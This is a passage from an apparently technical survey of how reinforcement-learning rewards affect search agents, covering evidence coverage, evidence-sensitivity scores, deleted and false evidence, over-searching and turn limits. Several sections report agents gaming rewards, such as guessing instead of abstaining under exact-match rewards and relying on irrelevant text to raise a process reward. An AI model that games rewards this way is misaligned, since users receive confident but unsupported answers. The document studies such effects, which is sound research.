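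Accuracy could also reach 44 percent if the agent correctly answered about a third, instead of a fifth, of the questions without full coverage. It could do this through better recall from memory, luckier guesses, or evidence that the annotators did not mark. Auditors should therefore also report accuracy on the questions without full coverage.

As mentioned earlier, the two agents of Huang and colleagues had similar answer F1 at equal coverage, which points to better acquisition rather than better use. But, as the researchers warn, the questions at each coverage level differed between the agents. The example above shows why this matters. Suppose that the additional 20 percent of questions with full coverage are harder, and the agent answers only 40 percent of them correctly. Its accuracy with full coverage is then

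(40 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.4) / 60 = 53 percent

Accuracy on questions with full evidence coverage has fallen from 60 to 53 percent, although the agent uses the evidence as well as before on every question. Conversely, if Huang and colleagues' agent found evidence for harder questions and still matched the other agent's F1, its evidence use may have improved.

A better test would compare the agents only on questions where both found all the evidence. This audit has at most 142 such questions, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

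Liu and colleagues compared agents on 366 questions for which some agents found a sufficient document and others did not. Agents that found one answered correctly 73.8 percent of the time, and the others 2.2 percent.

The questions are the same, so difficulty cannot explain this gap. The gap strongly suggests that finding evidence matters on this benchmark and that agents can rarely answer from memory alone. Memory might still help an agent choose its queries, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

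They also classified each wrong answer as a retrieval gap, if the agent never found a sufficient document, or a utilization gap, if it found at least one and still failed. Retrieval gaps made up 51.6 to 64.1 percent of errors for five agents, but only 48.0 percent for Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6's accuracy was within a point of DeepSeek V4 Pro's, so two agents with nearly equal scores can fail for different reasons.

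The boundary between these gaps is somewhat arbitrary. An agent that found one of three sufficient documents is counted as having a utilization gap, even if the other two would have helped. Not every utilization gap is a reasoning error. Some wrong answers differed from the reference only in wording or formatting, and some agents ran out of context before answering.

### PROGRESS: more complete queries, but no turn counts

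The *PROGRESS* experiment by Paul and colleagues also suggests that a coverage reward mainly affects whether a model finds evidence. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with their reward for matching a larger model's list of queries, and compared it with a model trained without that reward.

They then gave the queries from 1,000 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 1,000 MuSiQue questions to three judge models, which assessed whether the queries for each question together covered all the information it needed. The share of questions with full coverage rose from 29.8 to 40.6 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 18.1 to 24.9 percent on MuSiQue. The share of queries that asked for only one fact rose by about two percentage points on each dataset.

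These improvements are close to what the reward targeted, so they mainly show that training worked as intended. The agents also retrieved the answer more often, which is more informative. Paul and colleagues measured this by checking whether the answer appeared in any retrieved passage. The table gives averages over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue for two choices of training data. Natural Questions consists mostly of single-hop questions.

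| Training questions | Coverage reward | Answer in retrieved text (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions and HotpotQA | No | 38.7 | 28.6 |
| Natural Questions and HotpotQA | Yes | 45.0 | 30.2 |
| HotpotQA only | No | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| HotpotQA only | Yes | 45.8 | 31.3 |

In both comparisons, retrieval improved more than accuracy. With the coverage reward, the number of exact matches for every 100 questions where the agent retrieved the answer fell from about 74 to 67 or 68. This ratio doesn't measure the agent's accuracy when it has the evidence, because some correct answers come from memory, but it doesn't suggest that the agent used evidence better. With a smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters, exact match rose by only 0.8 points.

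Paul and colleagues do not report how many searches either agent made. This omission matters because an agent could improve on both measures by searching more, without writing better individual queries. Extra queries can only add to the information requested, and extra passages can only raise the chance that one of them contains the answer.

One of their examples shows better queries at the same depth. The question was about the record label of the performer of "Sanctuary". The agent trained without the coverage reward sent the whole question to the retriever twice. The agent trained with it first searched for the performer of "Sanctuary", then for Dave Douglas's record label. A single example can't show that this difference was typical.

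Checking for the answer string can also misjudge individual passages. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage that identifies the governor as Linda Lingle does not mention her party, but the agent needs her name for its next query. A later passage that contains the answer may add nothing if the agent has already found her party.

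### Whether proof of a correct answer is worth another search

Coverage can rise without changing any answers. Huang and colleagues give the example of a question about where a historian of film had been a professor since 1966. The outcome-only agent needed three searches to find a passage that identified him as Robert A. Rosenstone and named Caltech. The agent trained with coverage credit found that passage on its first search, then searched for his name and Caltech and found another passage about his career there.

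Both agents answered correctly, but the first had half coverage and the second full coverage. The second agent's extra search counts as productive because it found a needed passage. If the first passage was already sufficient, the same search also counts as redundant. The second agent made fewer searches overall, but the researchers chose the example partly for that reason, and only three questions met their criteria.

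One argument for such a search is that it lets people check the answer. If an agent recalls a correct answer from memory, the user has to trust it or look for proof. An agent that retrieves the proof has done part of that work. On this view, a coverage reward can be useful even when accuracy stays the same.

The argument depends on whether the passages support the answer, which annotated coverage measures imperfectly. In the Rosenstone example, the extra passage doubled coverage but gave the user little more to check.

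*DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents with long-term memory, has measures that would suit search agents better. For each correct answer, a judge model decides whether the material the agent received is enough to establish it. Grounded accuracy is the share of all questions that the agent answers correctly and with sufficient support. The ungrounded-correct rate is the share of correct answers that lack sufficient support.

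Suppose an agent answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, 30 of them with support. Its grounded accuracy is 30 percent, and its ungrounded-correct rate is 40 percent because 20 of the 50 correct answers lack support. After training with a coverage reward, it still answers 50 correctly, but 40 now have support, so grounded accuracy rises to 40 percent and the ungrounded-correct rate falls to 20 percent. If the agent also makes an average of half a search more per question, it runs 50 additional searches for 10 more supported answers, or five searches for each. That may be worthwhile for medical questions but excessive for trivia.

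Supported answers are not necessarily more likely to be right. *PageRecall* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about machine-learning papers and cites pages as evidence. On 41 multiple-choice questions, 22 of the 25 supported answers were correct, as were 15 of the 16 unsupported ones. Withholding every unsupported answer would have cut accuracy from 90.2 to 53.7 percent, because the benchmark scores a blank as wrong.

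The result was different for 26 questions with free-form answers, where 8 of 14 supported answers were correct, compared with 5 of 12 unsupported ones. Withholding the unsupported answers would have removed seven wrong answers and five right ones, which might be worthwhile for someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. In the multiple-choice test, the same rule would have removed one wrong answer and 15 right ones.

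A coverage reward encourages an agent to search again without requiring it to withhold anything. The new search may find proof of the answer or evidence against it. It is easiest to justify when users read the sources or when the new evidence sometimes corrects a mistake. If users see only the answer, and the answer was already right, the extra search uses time and compute without helping them.

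## Tests that remove evidence or thinking

Even if an audit shows that an agent retrieved the paragraph on Malfunkshun before it answered "Malfunkshun", the model may have been able to give that answer without it. To find out, researchers can change one part of a trajectory, keep the rest the same, and see whether the agent's next step or answer changes.

### Hiding the latest search results

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, measure how much an agent's next step depends on what it has just read. Their method, CIPO, works as follows:

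1. The agent attempts a question as usual, and the software saves everything it writes.
2. After each search, the software takes the reasoning and the query that the agent wrote next. It calculates how likely the model was to write exactly those words, given all the text before them.
3. It repeats the calculation while blocking access to the latest search results. The passages stay in place, so the length and order of the text don't change, but the model can't draw on them. It can still read the question, its own reasoning and all earlier results.
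4. It compares the two log-probabilities:

score = [log p(next step, results visible) − log p(next step, results hidden)] / tokens in the next step

Suppose that, after its first search on the Mother Love Bone question, the agent identifies Andrew Wood and asks for his earlier band in 20 tokens. If the total log-probability of those tokens is −12 with the search results and −42 without them, the score is 30/20 = 1.5. This means each token was about 4.5 times as likely with the results, as a geometric average.

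A score near zero means that the agent was almost as likely to write the same words without the results. It may have already decided what to write, or it may have rightly ignored useless results. Some useful searches also score near zero. To find out which of two bands formed first, for example, the agent can plan both searches at the start, so its second query doesn't depend on the first results, although its answer does. A passage that the agent retrieves twice will tend to score low the second time, because the agent can still read the first copy.

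A negative score means that the results made the agent's actual next step less likely, which could happen if the agent sticks to a guess that the passages contradict. Guo and colleagues show that, before the division by length, the average score over everything the agent might write next equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This average is therefore never negative, even though individual scores can be.

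If an agent's search depth rose after training but the extra searches score near zero, its later reasoning and queries hardly depended on what those searches returned. This counts against the idea that it was reasoning better over new evidence. High scores show that the results affected the agent's later steps, but not that they helped, since a false passage can also change what the agent does next. The score leaves out the words of the final answer, so it misses evidence that the agent uses only there.

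Blocking access leaves passages present but unreadable, a kind of input that was absent from the model's training. Some of the drop in probability may come from this unfamiliar input rather than the loss of evidence. One check is to hide an irrelevant stretch of text of the same length. If hiding the evidence gives a score of 1.5 and hiding the irrelevant text gives 0.4, only about 1.1 is due to the evidence. Another check is to replace the evidence with the results of an unrelated query, which at least look like ordinary search results.

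### Rewarding the agent for reacting to evidence

Guo and colleagues use the score as a process reward, which changes what it measures. Any text that depends on the search results now earns reward, including a sentence copied from an irrelevant passage.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model. The middle columns give the percentage of trajectories whose reasoning relied on evidence supporting the answer and the percentage whose reasoning relied on irrelevant evidence.

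| Reward | Supporting evidence | Irrelevant evidence | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 21.9 | 11.3 | 37.2 |
| Evidence score only | 48.5 | 28.9 | 43.0 |
| Both | 60.7 | 9.1 | 50.4 |

With the evidence score alone, the agent relied more on all kinds of retrieved text, and its use of irrelevant evidence more than doubled. Adding the outcome reward made it more selective. A 3-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern.

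The size of the gain over outcome-only training is uncertain. The outcome-only scores are identical to those listed for Search-R1 on all seven benchmarks, but an agent trained with ordinary GRPO scores 42.9 in another comparison in the same paper. The gain over that agent is 7.5 points instead of 13.2.

The gain depended on which text the reward was based on. The smaller model's F1 was 45.6 with CIPO, 38.2 when Guo and colleagues hid random stretches of the same length, and 34.5 when they hid only irrelevant evidence. All three versions included the outcome reward, so a denser reward was not enough to produce the gain.

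Once an agent is trained to increase the score, a high score is weak evidence that it uses what it reads. Guo and colleagues therefore also used a judge model to classify whether each trajectory relied mainly on retrieved evidence or on the agent's own knowledge. The judge classified 41.9 percent of CIPO trajectories as evidence-driven, compared with 29.9 percent for IGPO, the information-gain method described earlier. But the judge sees only the text, so an agent that has learned to repeat its search results will look evidence-driven whether or not it needed them.

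The share of IGPO trajectories that relied mainly on the model's own knowledge rose during training. Evidently, agents trained with a reward for becoming more confident in the true answer can still run searches that only confirm what the model already believed. Guo and colleagues don't report search depth for either method, so it is unclear whether the agents also searched more.

### Deleting the evidence

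In *ECHOSPEC*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) changed the document collection itself instead of hiding text from the model. They took 1,114 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and identified the passage that states each answer. In one version of the collection, they deleted this passage, then searched repeatedly for other passages that revealed the answer and deleted those too. The agent should then decline to answer, which the prompt allows.

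Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47 percent of the questions whose evidence had been deleted. Yang and colleagues then trained it with the Search-R1 recipe, which rewards only exact matches, and within 100 steps abstention fell to between 3 and 14 percent across three seeds. This reward favours guessing because a guess is occasionally right and an abstention always earns zero, as was also true for training questions with missing documents.

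Their own reward gives 1 for a correct answer supported by the right passage, 0 for abstaining on an answerable question and −λ for a wrong answer. If the agent has found the passage and its answer has probability p of being right, answering beats abstaining when

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, which simplifies to p > λ/(1 + λ)

With exact match, λ is zero and any guess is worthwhile. At λ = 0.1, the value Yang and colleagues used in training, the agent should answer if it is more than about 9 percent sure, and at λ = 1 if it is more than 50 percent sure. Dividing by the standard deviation would cancel λ in a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, just as it cancels the weight of a coverage bonus, so they leave out that step.

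Outcome training mainly removed a general habit of refusing, rather than the model's ability to notice missing evidence. Most of the untrained model's refusals did not depend on the evidence, and every model in this test abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was deleted than when it was intact. Abstention also depends heavily on the prompt. On deleted-evidence questions, the released Search-R1 agent abstained 0.2 percent of the time with its usual prompt and 36.6 percent with a prompt that offered the option to abstain. With the second prompt, it also abstained on 30.2 percent of the questions whose evidence was intact.

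Deleting the marked evidence could also test a coverage-trained agent. If accuracy stayed the same, neither finding that evidence nor reasoning over it could explain the agent's correct answers. If accuracy fell, the evidence mattered, but we would not know whether training had made the agent better at finding evidence or at using it. The number of searches is hard to interpret here, because an agent has good reason to keep searching for a missing document.

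### False copies in front of the true source

Yang and colleagues also left the evidence in place and added pages that repeat a false answer. In one example, the agents had to find when the man for whom William Flannery was an architect entered the publishing business. That man was William Randolph Hearst, who entered it in 1887, but eight added pages give the year as 1890. Search-R1 searched once, read the false pages and answered 1890. The agent that Yang and colleagues trained searched three times, found the article on Hearst and answered 1887.

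Across the test questions, eight false copies reduced Search-R1's average from 2.52 searches to 1.94. True copies reduced it by about the same amount in a comparable run. The agent apparently stopped once a passage stated an answer, true or false. In such a case, a shorter search is not more efficient, and an extra search can correct a real error.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the failure lies in acquiring evidence. The table shows results for their agent trained on exact match and includes only questions it answered correctly before they added the copies. The overall figures are calculated from the other columns.

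| False copies | Retrieved the true source (%) | Gave the false answer after retrieving it (%) | Gave the false answer without retrieving it (%) | Gave the false answer overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 27.0 | 56.8 | 35 |
| 8 | 31.2 | 33.7 | 81.9 | 67 |

Increasing the copies from one to eight made little difference when the agent had the true source in its context. The copies did harm mainly by filling the top search results and leading the agent to stop searching early. If we change one column at a time, the drop in retrieval accounts for 12 to 20 points of the 32-point rise, depending on the order of the changes. Most of the rest comes from trajectories without the true source, where the agent gave the false answer more often.

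This split has a weakness, because the questions on which the agent still found the true source may be easier. Forcing the agent to search is a more direct test. Yang and colleagues made Search-R1 search at least three times and removed passages it had already seen from later results. With these changes, Search-R1 retrieved the true source for 29.5 percent of all questions, slightly more often than their own agent (25.8 percent). Yet it switched to the false answer on 55.5 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 28.9 percent for their agent.

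Search-R1 almost never abstained in that run, which could explain part of the gap. With a different prompt that led it to abstain more, it still gave the false answer 58.7 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues write that such agents search for confirmation of the false answer and sometimes follow the majority even after retrieving the true source. The way agents gather evidence therefore explains much of the failure, but poor use of that evidence also contributes.

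Their training also includes a coverage reward, which the agent receives in addition to the answer reward for retrieving the true source and, in a smaller amount, the articles that lead to it. Removing the coverage reward barely changed the results. The agent retrieved the true source for 26.2 percent of questions without it and 25.8 percent with it, although the version without it had only one seed. The demonstrations before reinforcement learning mattered much more. With neither the demonstrations nor the coverage reward, the agent retrieved the true source for 9.4 percent of questions. When a weaker model had produced the demonstrations, the coverage reward raised the rate from 20.5 to 23.5 percent. As in Han and colleagues' experiments, good demonstrations accounted for most of the improvement that one might have credited to the coverage reward.

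### Training with less written reasoning

If an agent does better because it thinks more, it should do worse when it writes out less of its thinking. Xu and colleagues tested this by retraining Search-R1 with two prompts, one telling the model to reason in writing and the other telling it to use the search results directly.

Dropping the instruction raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's average accuracy by about two points, but raised a 3-billion-parameter agent's only from 28.9 to 29.7 percent. The table breaks down the larger agent's results, with the three single-hop benchmarks combined.

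| Prompt | Single-hop average | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning required | 50.2 | 36.1 | 38.6 | 16.3 | 40.6 |
| Reasoning not requested | 52.0 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 15.6 | 45.3 |

The largest gain was on HotpotQA, which was part of the training data. The agent did slightly worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, two multi-hop benchmarks it was not trained on. Written reasoning may still help when an agent has to combine facts to answer unfamiliar questions, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

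Xu and colleagues plot response lengths without listing them, so the exact number of tokens saved isn't available. Their setup limited each response to 500 tokens. They also found that Search-R1 was less accurate on trajectories with more reasoning tokens or more retrieved tokens. They acknowledge that other factors may be involved, and harder questions are an obvious possibility.

The experiment shows that an agent can reach at least the same average accuracy without being required to write out its reasoning. A rise in thinking length by itself is therefore poor evidence of better reasoning. But the prompts differed throughout training, and the run with required reasoning collapsed, so some of the gap may come from unstable training. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if an agent that had learned to reason in writing had to stop.

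One test is to delete a trained agent's reasoning before each query and make it write the query immediately. A drop in coverage would suggest that the reasoning was helping the agent find evidence. Deleting only the reasoning before the final answer, with the searches held fixed, would test whether reasoning helps the agent use evidence. In both tests, a drop could also come from the unfamiliar format, since the agent has always reasoned before acting. Replacing the reasoning with neutral text of the same length would help separate the two explanations, as would running the same test on the agent before training. A model can also reason without writing anything down, so an unchanged score would not prove that the agent had stopped reasoning.

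### Giving both agents the same evidence

The most direct test of better reasoning over evidence removes search. The researcher takes questions with a complete support set and gives the agent the same documents, in the same order, before and after training, with search disabled. If both versions answer equally well, better use of evidence cannot explain why the trained agent does better when it searches for itself. The remaining explanations are better evidence acquisition, recovery from searching too little, and searches that add nothing.

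An agent trained on outcome rewards alone should take the same test. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that, in a controlled setting where prior knowledge and evidence conflicted, outcome rewards taught models to follow the evidence when they should, provided that choice had succeeded often enough during training. If a coverage-trained agent gets better at using evidence, the coverage reward may therefore not be the cause.

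The test is more informative if the agents also read each other's search results. In this invented example, each figure is the percentage of correct answers.

| Evidence | Read by the untrained agent | Read by the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Collected by the untrained agent | 36 | 38 |
| Collected by the trained agent | 43 | 45 |
| Complete support set | 60 | 62 |

Training raised accuracy from 36 to 45 percent. Seven of the nine percentage points come from better evidence and two from better reading. The last row confirms the small gain in reading.

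No study of search agents seems to have run exactly this test. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the closest one. They took agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning and gave them the trajectories of other agents, including the original model. Each agent then had to answer from those trajectories without searching.

The trained agents scored higher than the original model when both used the original model's evidence. The F1 gains were 3.50 points for Search-R1, 2.99 for ReSearch, 2.24 for DeepResearcher and 0.93 for ASearcher. This suggests that training improved how the agents use evidence. At least the first three learned from outcome rewards, not coverage rewards.

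ASearcher's F1 was 39.8 when it searched for itself, 6.3 points higher than the original model's 33.5. When it read the original model's evidence instead, its gain was only 0.93 points, about 15 percent of that difference, so most of its advantage probably came from collecting better evidence.

However, Shao and colleagues never had the original model reread its own full record and answer again, which alone might have raised its score by a point or two. The records also contained the original model's reasoning, which could have helped or misled the readers, and the evidence was often incomplete.

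In the same work, only 8 percent of Search-R1's reasoning steps were supported by the evidence it had retrieved, compared with 27 percent for the original model when its prompt included a few examples. Search-R1 was still the best at answering from other agents' records. Because an agent can answer well from the evidence even when its written reasoning is poorly supported, the test should compare answers rather than the text that precedes them.

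Equal-evidence tests also need to disable search, because a model that keeps searching without answering can look as if it doesn't understand the passages. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave models short passages that settled the question. With search disabled, Nemotron answered correctly 89 percent of the time. With the same passages and search enabled, it answered correctly in only 21 of 52 attempts. In 19 of the 51 attempts that ran to completion, it searched up to the limit of 20 rounds and gave no answer.

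The version with search can instead be used to count redundant searches under controlled conditions. A second model, Qwen3.5, still made almost eight searches per question after receiving the decisive passages, about half as many as without them. Giving the passages at the start to agents trained with and without a coverage reward would show directly whether the reward teaches an agent to keep searching once it has enough evidence.

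Test questions also need to leave room for improvement. In a larger experiment by Pagadala and colleagues, three of four models answered more than 93 percent of questions correctly from supplied passages. Training could hardly raise those scores, even if it made the models much better at reading harder material. On *MERRIN* (2026), a benchmark that combines web pages, images and video, perfect sources raised accuracy only from 40.1 to 47.7 percent, which leaves far more room for gains from using evidence better. Part of that rise came from removing the other search results, which had distracted the agent. An equal-evidence test with only the needed documents would miss improvements in ignoring distractions, so it should also give every agent the same irrelevant passages.

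### Questions the model cannot answer from memory

Even with identical evidence, a trained agent could do better because it can answer more questions from memory, which would look like better reading. *MMSearch-R1* (2025), which trains a model to search with text and images, reports that the share of questions answered correctly without search rose after reinforcement learning.

The simplest control is to ask the model the questions without any documents and keep only those it gets wrong, as Pagadala and colleagues did. This screening should cover the agent before and after training, since either version may know answers that the other does not. A single attempt is a weak filter because an agent that recalls an answer 30 percent of the time has a 70 percent chance of missing it once, but only a 34 percent chance of missing it three times. Shao and colleagues dropped questions that agents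 could answer within three attempts without searching.

Changing the facts is a stricter control. In one version of their collection, Yang and colleagues edited the passage containing the answer to give a different one, and counted only the new answer as correct. Search-R1's accuracy fell from 24.1 to 15.0 percent on one test set and from 28.5 to 19.3 percent on the other. Memory probably accounts for some of the drop, but the edited passage can also conflict with other pages, and an agent that notices the conflict may be right to distrust the edit.

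Questions about events after the model's training data ended avoid this conflict, because the documents are genuine and the model cannot have memorised the answers. If a trained agent keeps its advantage on these questions, better recall of the answers cannot be the reason. If the advantage disappears, the earlier gain may have come from memory or from familiarity with the kind of question in the training set.

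The cut-off has to be later than all stages of training, including reinforcement learning, and the document collection has to contain the new facts, which rules out the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Each step of a multi-hop question also needs checking. If a question asks where the winner of a recent election was born, the training data can't include the result but may include the winner's birthplace, so the model could answer the second step without searching once it has found the name. Some new answers are also easy to guess, for instance when an incumbent wins again. Asking both agents the same questions without documents would show how often they guess correctly.

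## Tests that limit search turns and count their cost

An agent that searches five times per question may need all five searches, or training may simply have taught it to make them. Researchers can investigate this by changing the agent's search limit. If accuracy falls when they lower the limit, the agent depended on its later searches. If accuracy stays flat when they raise it, the agent's accuracy was not limited by a lack of turns.

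### Raising the limit

Zhao and colleagues ran this experiment with the four training methods they had compared under a four-turn limit. They trained Qwen3-8B agents with limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 turns, then tested every agent under all four limits. The table shows the percentage of exact matches when the training and test limits were the same, with average search turns in brackets.

| Limit | Outcome-only | IGPO | GiGPO | Tree-GRPO |
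|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.5 (1.72) | 49.1 (3.00) | 47.2 (1.62) | 44.6 (2.07) |
| 8 | 44.3 (4.00) | 45.2 (2.70) | 43.4 (1.42) | 44.7 (2.01) |
| 16 | 37.9 (2.51) | 42.2 (2.96) | 45.0 (1.55) | 42.7 (1.69) |
| 32 | 43.3 (5.40) | 44.9 (2.16) | 42.3 (1.41) | 44.3 (2.54) |

Raising only the test limit made almost no difference. Zhao and colleagues write that no method gained more than 0.3 points, but their detailed results contain one exception, an outcome-only agent that rose from 44.3 to 44.8 percent. Most agents searched about as often as before and left the extra turns unused.

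Raising the training limit as well made three of the four methods worse. The outcome-only, IGPO and GiGPO agents scored about five points higher with limits of 4 turns than with limits of 32, while Tree-GRPO hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues attribute the losses to unstable training on long trajectories. The best limit probably depends on the method. *ZipRL* (2026), which trains an agent to compress its context as it searches, got better results with a training limit of 20 turns than with 5 or 30.

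The paper's text and tables differ on how much the agents searched at the 32-turn limit. The text gives about 8 turns for the outcome-only and IGPO agents and about 4 for the other two, but the tables give the lower figures shown above. According to the tables, IGPO led to less than half as much searching as the outcome reward at this limit, but much more at the four-turn limit. The training limit can therefore change which reward appears to lengthen search.

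Zhao and colleagues also warn that an agent can almost always answer these questions within 8 searches. Accuracy that stays flat beyond 8 searches is therefore weak evidence about harder questions.

### Lowering the limit

When Zhao and colleagues tested the outcome-only agent trained with 32 turns on a limit of 4, its accuracy fell from 43.3 to 22.1 percent. The outcome-only agent trained with 4 turns scored 49.5 percent with fewer than two searches per question. The 21-point drop therefore reflects how much the first agent depended on its later searches, even though most of the questions did not require them.

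Missing evidence probably doesn't explain all of the drop. The outcome-only agent trained with 8 turns fell from 39.6 to 15.0 percent on PopQA when the test limit was 4 turns. PopQA's single-hop questions should rarely need more than three searches, and the agent trained with 4 turns scored 42.8 percent on them. The agent trained with 8 turns normally made four searches, so the lower limit probably ended many attempts before it had written an answer. A fairer test would turn off the search tool at the limit and ask the agent to answer from what it has found.

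### Searching for answers that do not exist

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, studied a drawback of searching that most benchmarks don't measure. They collected 1,188 questions, half of them answerable. The others have answers nobody knows ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), rest on a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). The correct response to these is to abstain, for example by expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification.

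Nine models answered the questions without search and again with up to ten searches of a recent copy of Wikipedia. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent. On the unanswerable ones, correct abstentions fell from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8 to 27.5 percent.

Xie and colleagues suggest that documents mostly record what people know rather than what they don't. Only 13 to 22 percent of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. A model abstained correctly at least 89 percent of the time when it found only such documents, but at most 20 percent of the time when it found only documents that seemed to support an answer. The questions in these two groups differ, so the documents may not explain the whole gap.

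Researchers who train with coverage rewards often use HotpotQA, where every question has an answer. An agent could learn there that more searching always helps, and tests on the same benchmark would not reveal the harm from learning this.

### Tokens Per Correctness

To compare costs, Xie and colleagues define Tokens Per Correctness, or TPC, as the total cost of all questions divided by the number of correct responses. Correct abstentions count as correct responses. The cost of one question is

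cost = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches

Suppose an agent searches once per question, writes 300 tokens and reads 2,000. Each question counts as 1,300 tokens: 300 for writing, 500 for the search and 500 for reading. If the agent gets 60 of 100 questions right, its TPC is 130,000/60, or about 2,170. A second agent searches three times, writes 500 tokens and reads 6,000, so each question counts as 3,500 tokens. It gets 65 right, so its TPC is 350,000/65, or about 5,380. The second agent's total is 220,000 tokens higher, or 44,000 for each of the five additional correct answers.

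The last figure is often more useful for deciding whether to search more. TPC rises whenever cost grows by a larger percentage than the number of correct responses, even if the extra answers are worth the money. Xie and colleagues similarly say that more searching is acceptable in medicine or legal research than in casual conversation.

The weight of 500 per search also looks too low. Xie and colleagues base it on prices of $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million output tokens, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. Their TPC figures therefore probably understate the cost of using a paid search engine.

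In the main experiment, search doubled average TPC from 382 to 765. In a separate test of OpenAI's o4-mini, Xie and colleagues raised the search limit from 0 to 19. Overall accuracy, the average of answer accuracy and abstention accuracy, rose from 57.4 percent with no search to 60.9 percent with a limit of three. At a limit of 19, overall accuracy was 60.1 percent, while TPC had almost doubled from 4,661 to 9,120. These TPC values are far above o4-mini's 1,020 in the main experiment with a limit of ten, so only the trend within this test is safe to use.

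Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high also barely changed accuracy. TPC rose from 517 to 1,492, while answer accuracy rose from 74.1 to 74.6 percent and abstention accuracy fell from 46.6 to 45.4 percent.

### How many searches an answer needed

Xie and colleagues also ran a cut-off test on questions a model had answered correctly. They removed its searches one at a time, starting with the last, and each time made the model answer from those that remained. They took the smallest number of searches that still produced a correct answer as the number needed.

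Six models averaged 0.62 searches on these questions but needed only 0.36, an excess of about 70 percent, or about a quarter of a search per question. The test probably overstates the excess, because it counts the earliest correct response even if that was a lucky guess. But it also leaves out the questions the model got wrong, where the excess may have been greater.

Average TPC rose much further, from 733 to 2,607, when Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages, although answer accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. They conclude that models search much more when retrieval is poor. Longer web passages could account for some of the increase, since TPC also counts the text a model reads. This is another reason to compare rewards on the same document collection.

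### A long search that succeeded

*KARL* (2026), a report from the company Databricks, gives an example in which a long search succeeded. On one hard question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped after 25 steps and GLM 4.5 Air used all 200 permitted steps, both without finding the answer. Databricks' own agent, trained from GLM 4.5 Air by rewarding final answers, answered correctly at step 155.

The aggregate results partly support this account. A version trained only on BrowseComp-Plus became steadily more accurate as the test limit rose from 10 to 200 steps, so the extra steps helped on these questions. Accuracy then stayed flat up to 400 steps. This agent had trained with a limit of 200 and, like those of Zhao and colleagues, gained little from a higher limit at test time.

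On average, however, training made searches shorter. The table covers 87 BrowseComp-Plus questions for which the model found all the needed documents in every attempt, both before and after training.

| Stage | Searches per question | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91 | 53 |
| After one round | 52 | 64 |
| After two rounds | 32 | 71 |

Most of these searches came after the agent had found all the evidence, and training mainly removed these late searches. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the average number of late searches fell from 134 to 57. The comparison uses the same questions at every stage and coverage was always complete, so the rise in accuracy is good evidence that the agent got better at using what it had found.

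Part of the improvement probably came from better summaries. When the search history gets too long, the model replaces it with a summary. *KARL* reports a test of the BrowseComp-Plus version that varied which model searched and which wrote the summaries. The untrained model scored 44 percent when it did both jobs. Using the trained model only for searching raised the score to 46 percent, using it only for summaries raised it to 54 percent, and using it for both raised it to 57 percent. On hard questions, the value of another search may depend largely on whether the agent keeps the evidence it has already found.

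Shorter searches were not always better, either. The trained agent gave up early more often than the original model, possibly because it had learned to associate short searches with correct answers.

### Accuracy and turns on hard browsing questions

Later searches should be most useful on benchmarks like BrowseComp, where agents often need dozens of steps. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) compares several agents on BrowseComp by accuracy and average number of steps. SMTL is the paper's own agent, tested with two step budgets.

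| Agent | Average steps | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SMTL, smaller budget | 60.4 | 44.6 |
| SMTL, larger budget | 150.7 | 48.6 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 75.2 | 43.4 |
| MiroThinker | 206.0 | 41.2 |

With the larger budget, SMTL took about 90 more steps per question and its accuracy rose by four percentage points. MiroThinker took the most steps and was the least accurate, but it is a different model with different training, so its score does not show how much its steps helped.

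The number of tool calls per turn matters in these tests, as it does with training curves. *W&D* (2026) plots BrowseComp accuracy against average turns for agents that make one tool call per turn and agents that make several. The agents that made several calls per turn needed fewer turns to finish.

A larger budget can raise accuracy simply because more attempts end with an answer. *Glasseek* (2026) gave a 9-billion-parameter agent 500 turns per BrowseComp question, and it scored 54.5 percent on the first attempt. The score rose to 61.6 percent when the agent was allowed up to four restarts, each only after an attempt ran out of turns without an answer. The number of turns used doesn't reliably show whether an agent is searching with restraint or making progress. *Harness-Search* (2026) reports that an agent free to decide when to organise its findings may keep searching until the turns run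 out, and retrieve less of the needed evidence.

Memory makes the low end of these plots harder to interpret. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) finds that agents finish many BrowseComp questions in very few turns because they already suspect the answer and search only to confirm it. These short searches largely disappear on recent questions. If a reward makes an agent search longer on the older questions, the agent may only be checking what it remembers more thoroughly.

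### The matched-turn test

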